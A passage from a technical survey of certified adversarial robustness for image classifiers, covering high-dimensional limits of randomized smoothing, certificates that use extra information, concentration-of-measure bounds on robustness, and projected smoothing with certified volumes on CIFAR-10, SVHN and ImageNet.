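An ℓ₂ certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate, but a weak one. Changing all d coordinates by t produces a change of ℓ₂ length t·√d, so the largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ₂ ball of radius R has radius R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 guarantees only about 2.3/255 in ℓ∞. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is 388, and the same ℓ₂ radius guarantees only 0.33/255. Reaching the usual 8/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ₂ radius of about 12, which requires σ of at least 3.2 with 100,000 votes. The accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier had already fallen to 44 percent at σ = 1.

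The ℓ₂ radius need not shrink as dimension grows. Doubling an image's width and height gives four pixels for each old one, and averaging those four halves the noise. A classifier that averages first can therefore tolerate twice the σ, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its certified ℓ₂ radius doubles. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same, because √d doubles too. This argument compares two versions of the same image, but *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that vote shares at a given σ are roughly constant across actual datasets. The ℓ₂ radius therefore stays about the same as dimension grows, and the ℓ∞ radius falls.

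Could a different kind of noise do better? Several groups proved in 2020 and 2021 that it mostly can't, under somewhat different assumptions.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric around zero and continuous. Their argument uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, but an attacker who moves every coordinate by t moves the sum by t·d. A t of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote. With p₁ and p₂ as the vote shares of the top two classes, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius is at most

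σ/(2√2·√d) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ ).

When p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, this comes to about 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√d. So no other noise of this type can beat Gaussian noise by more than a factor of about three at the same σ. For ℓ₂, the same theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on d. Some other distributions are worse than Gaussian noise. If the noise is drawn uniformly from a cube and the proof has to hold for every base classifier, σ has to grow like √d to keep even the ℓ₂ radius constant.

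In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) drop nearly all the conditions on the noise. They show that in high dimension, a proof that uses only the label probabilities cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. This limit applies to any noise distribution, even one that varies arbitrarily from input to input. They describe Blum and colleagues' result as more indirect. It shows that for every ℓₚ norm with p above 2, including ℓ∞, any suitable noise must be large in individual coordinates. That suggests the noise would obscure the image but doesn't prove that classification fails.

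The choice of noise does matter for the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. Yang and colleagues replaced Laplace noise with uniform noise. At an ℓ₁ radius of 3, this raised certified accuracy from 7 to 27 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 19 to 33 percent on ImageNet.

A 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues sounds more pessimistic because it concerns ℓ₂. As *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates it, the certified ℓ₂ radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin is less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability just over the top class's vote share. The 2024 paper concludes that the ℓ₂ radius diminishes as d grows, but this seems to be a misreading for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit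 of roughly 5σ in any dimension. The sampling ceiling of 3.8σ is already lower. The bound would shrink with d only if the total length of the noise stayed fixed.

The theorems of Kumar and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues limit what one can prove from vote shares, but they don't show that smoothed classifiers are fragile in high dimension. The classifier in the example above, which errs only when the noise vector is unusually long, has a true radius almost six times its certified one, and a proof that used more information about it could certify a larger radius.

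### Certificates that use more information

Li and colleagues collect the extra information by counting votes under a second noise distribution, then compute the worst base classifier consistent with both vote shares. Suppose the second distribution contains only the shorter noise vectors from the first, and the base classifier gets all of those right. The errors can't fill the half-space, because its boundary is 1.16 away and it would include some of the shorter vectors, so the errors must lie farther out.

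When there are two classes, one extra vote share, measured under a second distribution, is in principle enough for an exact certificate. But that distribution would have to cover exactly the region that the base classifier assigns to one class, and nobody knows that region for a neural network.

Li and colleagues' main theorem needs a weaker assumption, which they call concentration. The base classifier must be right on the shortest half of the Gaussian noise, or some other fixed share of the shortest noise, apart from a set of probability zero. Then for large enough d, double sampling certifies an ℓ₂ radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The vote uses a modified Gaussian that puts more of its probability near the centre, and they prove that the radius cannot grow in proportion to √d without noise of this kind.

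This avoids the impossibility results because the ℓ∞ radius no longer shrinks with dimension, but the guaranteed radius is small. At σ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255, for sufficiently large images. An ordinary certificate with a vote share of 0.99 gives about 0.8/255 on ImageNet and 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only for large images.

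Li and colleagues find that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the assumption for a significant portion of inputs. But no finite number of votes can show that a classifier never errs on short noise, and in their simulations this uncertainty quickly suppressed the √d growth. The certificates they compute don't rely on the assumption. They use confidence intervals for both vote shares, and remain valid if the classifier makes some errors close to the image.

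The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ₂ radius of 2 on 1,000 test images per dataset, for networks trained simply by adding noise. Both methods use 100,000 votes in total.

| Data | One vote share | Two vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% |

Gains were smaller at small radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, for example, certified accuracy rose from 47.0 to 48.4 percent. Both columns use the modified noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with the best training methods and the standard certificate, does about as well as double sampling or slightly better. So double sampling gives a tighter proof for a given classifier, but it had not produced better certified accuracy overall. Li and colleagues think training methods designed for double sampling might change that. Earlier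 attempts to add information about the gradient of the vote share had brought only marginal gains and needed many samples.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use certificates for neighbouring inputs instead. If a point x₂ has a certified radius r₂ and its ball contains x₁, then x₁ is safe up to a distance of r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖. They search for a neighbour that makes this distance larger than the certified radius at x₁. They also try combining two neighbouring balls, and ignoring the part of a ball that lies outside the range of valid pixel values. The best of these methods improved the certificate for more than 80 percent of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, by 5 percent on average. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to have large certified radii, certified accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. The search raised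 the time per Tiny-ImageNet image from 0.12 seconds to between 1.1 and 8 seconds, with only 1,000 votes per evaluation.

The single-neighbour version could never help if the vote shares were known exactly. Moving the input by a distance s changes σ·Φ⁻¹(p) by at most s, which Cohen and colleagues note can also be used to prove their theorem, so r₂ could not exceed r₁ by more than ‖x₂ − x₁‖. Any gain from a single neighbour must therefore come from sampling error. Searching many neighbours and keeping the largest estimate tends to select overestimates, so the stated confidence is reliable only if it accounts for the number of tries. This objection doesn't apply to the limits on pixel values, which add information, and it doesn't rule out gains from combining several balls.

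Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, tighten both the statistics and the geometry. The statistical part concerns the runner-up class. The formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p) treats all votes against the top class as if they went to one rival. Cohen and colleagues also proved a version that uses the runner-up's actual share:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

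If the top class has 45 percent of the votes and no other class has more than 5 percent, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the runner-up formula certifies a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5. But the runner-up formula needs confidence bounds that hold for every class at once. The standard correction divides the permitted risk by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues use the first 100 votes to merge the unpopular classes into groups, leaving three to five groups to correct for. In certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 votes, their method kept most of the simple formula's advantage at small radii and most of the runner-up formula's advantage at large ones. The grouping needs no extra runs of the network. Delattre and colleagues also show that some earlier shortcuts for the same problem understate the risk.

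The geometric part rules out the half-space by assuming that the base classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L. The top class's score drops from 1 to 0 abruptly at the half-space's boundary, but a score with Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least 1/L to drop that far. This gives a larger radius, mostly when the noise level σ is small or the vote is close. When σ is much larger than 1/L, the noise smooths out the difference between a gradual drop and an abrupt one, and the gain disappears.

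On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.12, the new radius moved certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. Delattre and colleagues say that the new certified accuracies are approximations, not guarantees. They estimated L by searching for the steepest slope near each image, which can miss a steeper one. For a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the search gave 19, whereas the guaranteed bound from multiplying the layers' constants is about 9.7 billion. With the guaranteed bound as L, the network's output could change almost as abruptly as a step, so the new radius is practically the same as the ordinary one.

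The prospects are better for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit. For LiResNet, one such network, the search gave 4.8 and the guaranteed bound is 6, so using the bound would weaken the result only slightly. A true certificate would also have to account for how the vote changes throughout the certified ball, but the experiment evaluated the vote only at the centre.

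## Does the data distribution limit how robust any classifier can be?

The data distribution limits how much tighter proofs and better classifiers can raise certified accuracy. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, and any classifier gives the wrong answer there for at least one of them. In 2018, several groups proved theorems suggesting that almost no robustness is possible on high-dimensional data, but these theorems assume that the data are spread out in a way that images probably are not.

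### Why errors can be close to almost every point

The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√n. Almost all of the surface therefore lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. For n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√n is about 0.018, so nearly every point in the northern hemisphere is within 0.1 of the southern one. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Nearly every point is also within 0.1 of any other region that covers at least half of the sphere, because a hemisphere has the least surface within a given distance of it among all such regions.

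Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a limit on classifiers. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere (there is always at least one). A random point of that class either gets the wrong label or has an adversarial example within distance ε along the surface, with probability at least

1 − αβ·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

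Here α is the highest density of the class divided by the density of the uniform distribution, and β is √(π/8), or about 0.63. The regions with other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so the points farther than ε from them cover at most a fraction β·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of it. Only these points are safe, so a point drawn from the class is safe with probability at most αβ·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

If the class is spread evenly over a hemisphere, α is 2. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, all but about 3 in 10 million points are then misclassified or vulnerable.

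Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a class spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.3 percent of points are misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ₂ distance of 1. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for CIFAR-10. (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), corrects a typo in the original theorem's exponent, and the 99.3 percent figure uses the corrected value.) The cube result is of little use for ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other.

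Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a related limit for classifiers that make some errors. It covers, among others, any class with a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. If the classifier errs on a share err of the class, its robust accuracy on that class starts to collapse once the attacker can make ℓ₂ changes larger than

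σ·√(2·ln(1/err)).

For an error rate of 1 percent, this distance is 3.0σ, and at twice that distance robust accuracy is at most 1 percent. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to only 5.3σ. By comparison, a typical point in 3,072 dimensions is about 55σ from the centre of its class. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already found the same pattern for data on two concentric spheres, where any model with a small constant error rate is vulnerable to changes of order 1/√n.

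This limit can apply to low-dimensional data too. Dohmatob's theorem covers some curved surfaces, with an attacker who moves along the surface, and data that a generator with a known Lipschitz constant produces from Gaussian noise. But it doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, since ln(1/err) is then infinite. The limit is also mild if σ is small compared with the distance between classes. For two Gaussian classes whose means are 2m apart, the boundary halfway between them is m from each mean, and the theorem's distance is also roughly m. The theorem therefore mainly rules out more robustness than this simple classifier already has.

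### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. Their answer is that the data must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all the probability lies in a set of very small volume. The term is confusing, because concentration of measure is strongest for evenly spread distributions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say "localized" instead. Formally, a distribution q in n dimensions is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set S has

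q(S) ≥ 1 − δ  and  volume(S) ≤ C·exp(−nε).

Pal and colleagues assume that the data lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. They prove that if a classifier has robust risk of at most δ against ℓ₂ changes of size ε, then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated. The constant C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

To see why, call that region A. Removing a layer of thickness ε from A leaves the points that no change of size ε can move out of A. Because the classifier is robust, this smaller region must contain at least 1 − δ of the class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about the volumes of sums of sets, implies that its volume is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of A, and hence at most exp(−nε) times. For example, taking 1 percent off the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

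That example also shows that the condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A class spread evenly over a ball of half the radius occupies only 2⁻ⁿ of the volume, so it counts as highly concentrated. The condition can also barely constrain the data when the classifier is trivial. If 95 percent of images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5 percent, however spread out the dog images are.

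Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that under these conditions there is a classifier with robust risk of at most δ + γ. It assigns class k to every point within ε of Sₖ, except points also within ε of another class's set.

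The proof relies on the separation between the sets and never uses their volume. When δ and γ are both zero, the result is essentially the theorem of Yang and colleagues for classes at least 2r apart. A distance of ε is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues think a cleverer construction might reduce the required distance from 2ε to ε. For example, if each class is a single point, the two points are 1.5 apart, and ε is 1, then the points are more than ε apart but their midpoint is within ε of both, so every classifier fails on at least one class.

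*Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a given classifier on a given sample. The condition describes how robust that classifier is but doesn't settle whether a better one exists.

### Why the theorems are compatible

Pal and colleagues construct an example on the sphere that makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 grows without limit towards P, so its peak α is infinite and the lower bound on the class's vulnerability is minus infinity.

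The classifier that separates the two classes at distance 0.1 from P is moderately more robust than the bound for spread-out data would allow. Class 1 points are equally likely to lie at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1, so half of them are vulnerable at ε = 0.05, compared with at least 97 percent for a class spread over a hemisphere in 3,072 dimensions. Almost none of class 2 is vulnerable, because nearly all of it lies close to the equator, far from P. Pal and colleagues get much better robustness by concentrating the two classes around opposite poles.

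The two sets of theorems agree once we rearrange the first. If nearly all of a class is safe at ε = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues implies that α is at least about 7 million. Their theorem therefore requires a robustly classified class to have an extremely high peak density, much as the theorems of Pal and colleagues require it to occupy a small volume. A class can have such a peak and still cover a wide angle. If it is spread evenly over a spherical cap, α is about 7 million when the cap extends about 85 degrees from its centre, only 5 degrees short of a hemisphere.

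### Existence doesn't provide an algorithm

The classifier in Pal and colleagues' general theorem depends on the sets Sₖ, and nobody knows these sets for photographs. The theorem gives no way to find them. (For data near low-dimensional subspaces, the same paper does construct a classifier.)

A limited sample can also be an obstacle, as in the earlier problem where a tiny coordinate reveals the label. Prach and Lampert prove that for any sample size, there is a family of such problems on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51 percent robust accuracy, barely better than guessing.

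Finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard even when there is enough data to identify one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such learning problems, in which ordinary learning is efficient but no efficient algorithm that learns only from estimated averages over the data can find the robust classifier. These problems are artificial, and it is unclear how closely image classification resembles them.

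### Distances between images

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes in three image datasets besides CIFAR-10. The table gives ℓ∞ distances between the closest training images with different labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for both exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual test radius | Closest pair | Half that distance |
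|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Some classifier is correct and robust on every training image up to a radius of half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. For CIFAR-10, this radius is about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

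This separation between classes is weaker evidence for a robust classifier than it appears, because points in high dimensions are far apart even when the classes overlap completely. If we generated 50,000 images of random noise at CIFAR-10's size and labeled each by a coin flip, the closest pair with different labels would be roughly 0.9 apart in ℓ∞. Some classifier would be robust on all 50,000 images, but none could beat 50 percent accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect robustness on the underlying distribution, though they expect high robustness on the test sets.

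Optimal transport gives a lower bound on robust error from the distances between images from different classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute the smallest robust error any classifier can achieve on two classes. The method in effect pairs as many images as possible from one class with images from the other, using only pairs within 2ε of each other. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair. If the classes are equally common and 10 percent of each can be paired, the robust error is at least 5 percent. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this to more classes and other measures of error.

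Yang and colleagues report that these bounds are zero for standard datasets at typical radii. The bounds must be zero if no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, and they would also be zero for the coin-flip images. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) points out that a bound of zero on a sample may not hold for the true distribution, so it also replaces each image with a small Gaussian cloud and obtains bounds above zero at larger radii. Those bounds depend on the width of the clouds, which is a guess about how the data vary between the observed images.

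### How tightly images cluster

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure the limit in a way that carries over to new images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of the data. An attacker can then cause an error on any image within ε of those mistakes, so the most robust classifier with that error rate makes its mistakes where few other images are nearby. They searched for a region that contains that share of the data and has as little of the rest as possible within ε. They restricted the search to simple shapes, such as everything outside a collection of boxes, so that results on a sample would be close to the true values.

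In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a search over error regions from a limited set of shapes gave an estimated limit on robustness far above what the best models of the time achieved. Concentration of measure therefore can't fully explain why those models were fragile. Searching over more shapes can only raise the estimated limit, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extended the method to half-spaces.

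But the method ignores labels, so it may place the errors on images that any sensible classifier would get right. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this by considering only regions where the labels are uncertain enough. This restriction can only lower the estimate, and probably makes it more realistic.

In the newest measurements, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to several resolutions. For each class, they fitted a box around all the images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical side of the box for a class of seeds was 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.054 at 96 × 96. The other datasets showed the same trend.

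The cube theorem is vacuous for boxes this small. With a typical side of 0.45, its lower bound on vulnerability stays below zero until the attacker can change a typical pixel by about half its full range. The attacks in the paper's experiments needed changes of about 1 percent of the range or less.

The exact volumes are uncertain because getting enough data to fit the boxes required adding dozens of altered copies of each image. Most of the shrinkage was common to all classes. At 96 × 96, a box around the entire seed dataset had a typical side of about 0.10. This shows that images in general occupy a tiny volume, but not that the classes are well separated, which robustness requires.

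Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked networks trained at each resolution and found that those trained at higher resolutions were easier to fool. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90 percent of images fell about 6-fold for food images and more than 20-fold for AI-generated images. They leave open whether the data or the networks cause this.

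The data can't be the main reason high-resolution networks are fragile. A classifier could average each large image down to about 64 × 64 before classifying it. Averaging never increases the mean squared change in pixel values, so this classifier would be about as robust per pixel as one for small images. Shafahi and colleagues prove an exact version of this for handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The limit on robustness per pixel stayed the same, but ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool. The fragility seems to come from how we build and train the networks.

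### Overlapping classes

Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. On CIFAR-10 this rate is small, since the best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's survey reach 99.5 percent accuracy.

Requiring robustness can increase the unavoidable error. A classifier that is right throughout a ball around an input is also right at a random point in that ball. No classifier's robust accuracy can therefore exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly perturbed data, where the classes may overlap more. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses this idea to derive an upper limit on certified accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains that requiring neighbouring points to receive the same label is itself a source of error. The limit is hard to calculate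 because it requires estimating how the classes overlap in thousands of dimensions.

Two theoretical results from autumn 2026 describe how the loss of accuracy grows with the size of the attack, ε. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier. The distance between them is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is regular enough, and at most of order √ε otherwise. A sufficiently flexible classifier therefore has to move its boundary only slightly to become robust to small attacks. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that in the worst case some extra error remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. The size of this error depends on how smoothly the class probabilities vary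 and on how much of the data lies where two classes are almost equally likely.

### The room above present certificates

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the results above is 41.78 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people reach about 90 percent, which is the most direct evidence of what the data allow and would leave room for about 48 more points. The estimate is rough because the study was small and used images produced by attacks on particular networks.

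There is no similarly direct estimate for ℓ₂. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured guarantee an ℓ₂ radius of only 0.106 on the CIFAR-10 training images, and LipNeXt already certifies 81.7 percent of test images at a larger radius, 36/255 (about 0.141). The true limit is probably much higher than 0.106, because two images that differ by 0.212 in one pixel value usually differ in many others too.

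## What is gained when data lie near low-dimensional subspaces?

The simplest model of a small region that holds nearly all the data is a linear subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin. The usual way to find one is principal component analysis (PCA). Its first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, the first 620 of the 3,072 components account for 99 percent of the variance.

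Networks still respond to directions outside the data's subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the training data lie in a subspace, a trained two-layer network has adversarial perturbations perpendicular to it. The data have no component in those directions, so training leaves the first layer's weights there at their random starting values. Smaller starting values, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust in those directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) shows that the ℓ∞ size of attacks that leave the data surface shrinks asymptotically to zero, while the size of attacks along the surface does not.

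Real image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 network using only the directions left over after those 620 components. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget of unrestricted attacks, these attacks succeeded about as often, and people could still easily recognize the images.

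### Projecting before smoothing

The obvious remedy is to remove the leftover directions before classifying. In the two-point example, both points lie on the x₁ axis, so PCA keeps x₁ and discards x₂. Since x₂ is then always 0, the tilted rule, sign(x₁ + 10x₂), becomes the upright rule, sign(x₁). Its true radius rises from 0.0995 to 1 without retraining, and changes to x₂ of any size no longer affect the prediction.

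Pfrommer and colleagues combine this with randomized smoothing. Let the columns of a matrix U be the first k principal components. The method reduces an image x to the k numbers Uᵀx, adds Gaussian noise to those numbers, reconstructs an image from each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the vote has a certified radius R in the small space, the prediction stays the same for every change δ to the original image that satisfies

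‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

Projection never lengthens a vector, so this region contains the ordinary ℓ₂ ball of radius R. It also contains changes of any size in the discarded directions, which makes it an infinite cylinder.

The radius is still σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that adding noise in the subspace is equivalent to adding it to the whole image and then projecting. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate has independent components with the same standard deviation along any set of perpendicular directions. Projection keeps k of these components and drops the rest. Projected smoothing is therefore ordinary smoothing of a base classifier that first projects its input.

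However, less noise reaches the network. At σ = 0.5, its typical length falls from 27.7 for a whole CIFAR-10 image to 10.6 for k = 450. This could raise the vote share and hence the radius, but Pfrommer and colleagues found radii very similar to those of ordinary smoothing. This is probably because training on noisy images already makes a network insensitive to much of the noise in uninformative directions.

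Ordinary smoothing doesn't completely learn to ignore the discarded directions. When Pfrommer and colleagues attacked both smoothed classifiers in those directions only, with ℓ∞ changes of 32/255, accuracy was 59 percent with ordinary smoothing and 79 percent with projected smoothing. When they also allowed changes of ℓ₂ length 1 in the kept directions, accuracy fell to 20 percent with ordinary smoothing and 35 percent with projected smoothing.

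Discarding noisy copies that don't resemble real data can invalidate the certificate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example on a line with σ = 1. A filter keeps only copies more than 1 away from zero, and each surviving copy is classified by its sign. At −0.1, the negative class gets 57.6 percent of the surviving votes, for which the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of copies that survive changes as the input moves. It remains valid if the filter keeps a convex region, or if the vote shares are calculated from all copies, including the discarded ones.

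### Using the reduction to add more noise

Awasthi and colleagues use the projection to increase σ. Noise has a length of about σ√d in the full d-dimensional space and σ√k in the k-dimensional subspace, so σ can grow by a factor of √(d/k) without the network receiving more noise than it did before. They keep 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel, which allows a factor of about 2.3. Their best results used about half that factor, so by this calculation σ was only about 13 percent higher than usual.

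They compared their method with a leading smoothing method of the time, which trains on adversarial examples. Both could certify at least 35 percent of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ₂ radius of 1, but accuracy on unaltered images was about 65 percent with the projection and 50 percent without it. At very small radii the unprojected classifier was better, because the projection loses some detail. This comparison is better evidence of a practical gain than the results of Pfrommer and colleagues, since it concerns ordinary ℓ₂ balls. But both networks were small by current standards, and a larger one might learn to ignore the extra noise without the projection.

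A projection can also improve ℓ∞ certificates. Without one, converting an ℓ₂ radius to an ℓ∞ radius requires dividing it by √d, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. With a projection, the divisor is the greatest ℓ₂ length that an ℓ∞ change of size 1 can have after projection, which lies between √k and √d. Calculating this divisor exactly is NP-hard, but any upper bound on it gives a valid certificate, and Awasthi and colleagues developed a fast algorithm for computing such a bound. They looked for subspaces with a small divisor and obtained a bound of 30.2 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 then guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0165 instead of 0.0090.

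The 1/√d limits on ℓ∞ certificates apply to proofs that use only vote shares. This proof also uses the fact that the classifier ignores certain directions, so the limits don't rule out the result. But the coordinates here are the image's frequency components, not its pixels, so the result isn't comparable with the usual ℓ∞ benchmarks.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* also smooths in fewer dimensions, but without discarding anything. It splits the pixels into two interleaved half-resolution images, smooths a separate classifier on each and adds their vote shares. If the top class's shares are p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ₂ radius for the whole image is

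R = (σ/√2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

When both shares equal p, this radius is √2 times the usual one, and the sampling ceiling rises from 3.8σ to 5.4σ if each half gets 100,000 votes. But each classifier has only half the pixels, which lowers its vote share. For two classes with a flat boundary and information divided equally between the halves, this loss exactly cancels the factor of √2. The paper reports substantial gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, probably because real networks don't make perfect use of a noisy full-size image.

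### A vastly larger volume with the same radius

Pfrommer and colleagues measure the size of their certified regions by volume. The whole cylinder is infinite, so they count only the part inside the cube of valid images and prove a lower bound on its volume. The table gives median volumes for correctly classified images, with k = 450 for CIFAR-10 and k = 150 for SVHN. ANCER fits an ellipsoid to each image. Its volumes are optimistic because choosing the noise separately for each image makes the certificates invalid.

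| Data | Method | Unaltered images | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | ANCER | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN | ANCER | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |
| SVHN | Projected smoothing | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in volume over ordinary smoothing is 1,202 orders of magnitude. A ball would gain as much if its radius grew 2.5-fold, because volume in 3,072 dimensions is proportional to the 3,072nd power of the radius. On SVHN, the equivalent growth in radius is 7.6-fold.

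The cylinder still extends only a distance R from the image in each of the kept directions, and an attacker who can choose any direction will choose one of those. The extra volume comes from the 2,622 discarded directions. The same effect appears in two dimensions when a disc of radius 0.1 is compared with a strip that extends 0.1 to either side of its centre line. Inside a square of side 1, the strip covers more than six times the area of the disc, but the shortest way out from the centre is 0.1 for both.

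The reported volumes also say very little about R. With d for the number of coordinates, the lower bound is

volume ≥ vₖ · rᵏ · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(d−k),

where vₖ is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1 and r can be any number up to R. Pixel values run from −1/2 to 1/2, and t is the smallest ℓ∞ norm of any input with the same projection as x. Increasing r widens the cylinder but leaves less room for the discarded directions in the formula, so the bound is largest at r = k(1 − 2t)/(2d). Pfrommer and colleagues treat t = 0.4 as typical of natural images, which makes the best r about 0.015 for CIFAR-10. By comparison, the median volume for ordinary smoothing corresponds to a ball of radius 0.5. A projected classifier with a certified radius of 0.02 would therefore get the same reported volume as one with a radius of 0.5. The true volume does increase with R, but the bound doesn't capture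 this.

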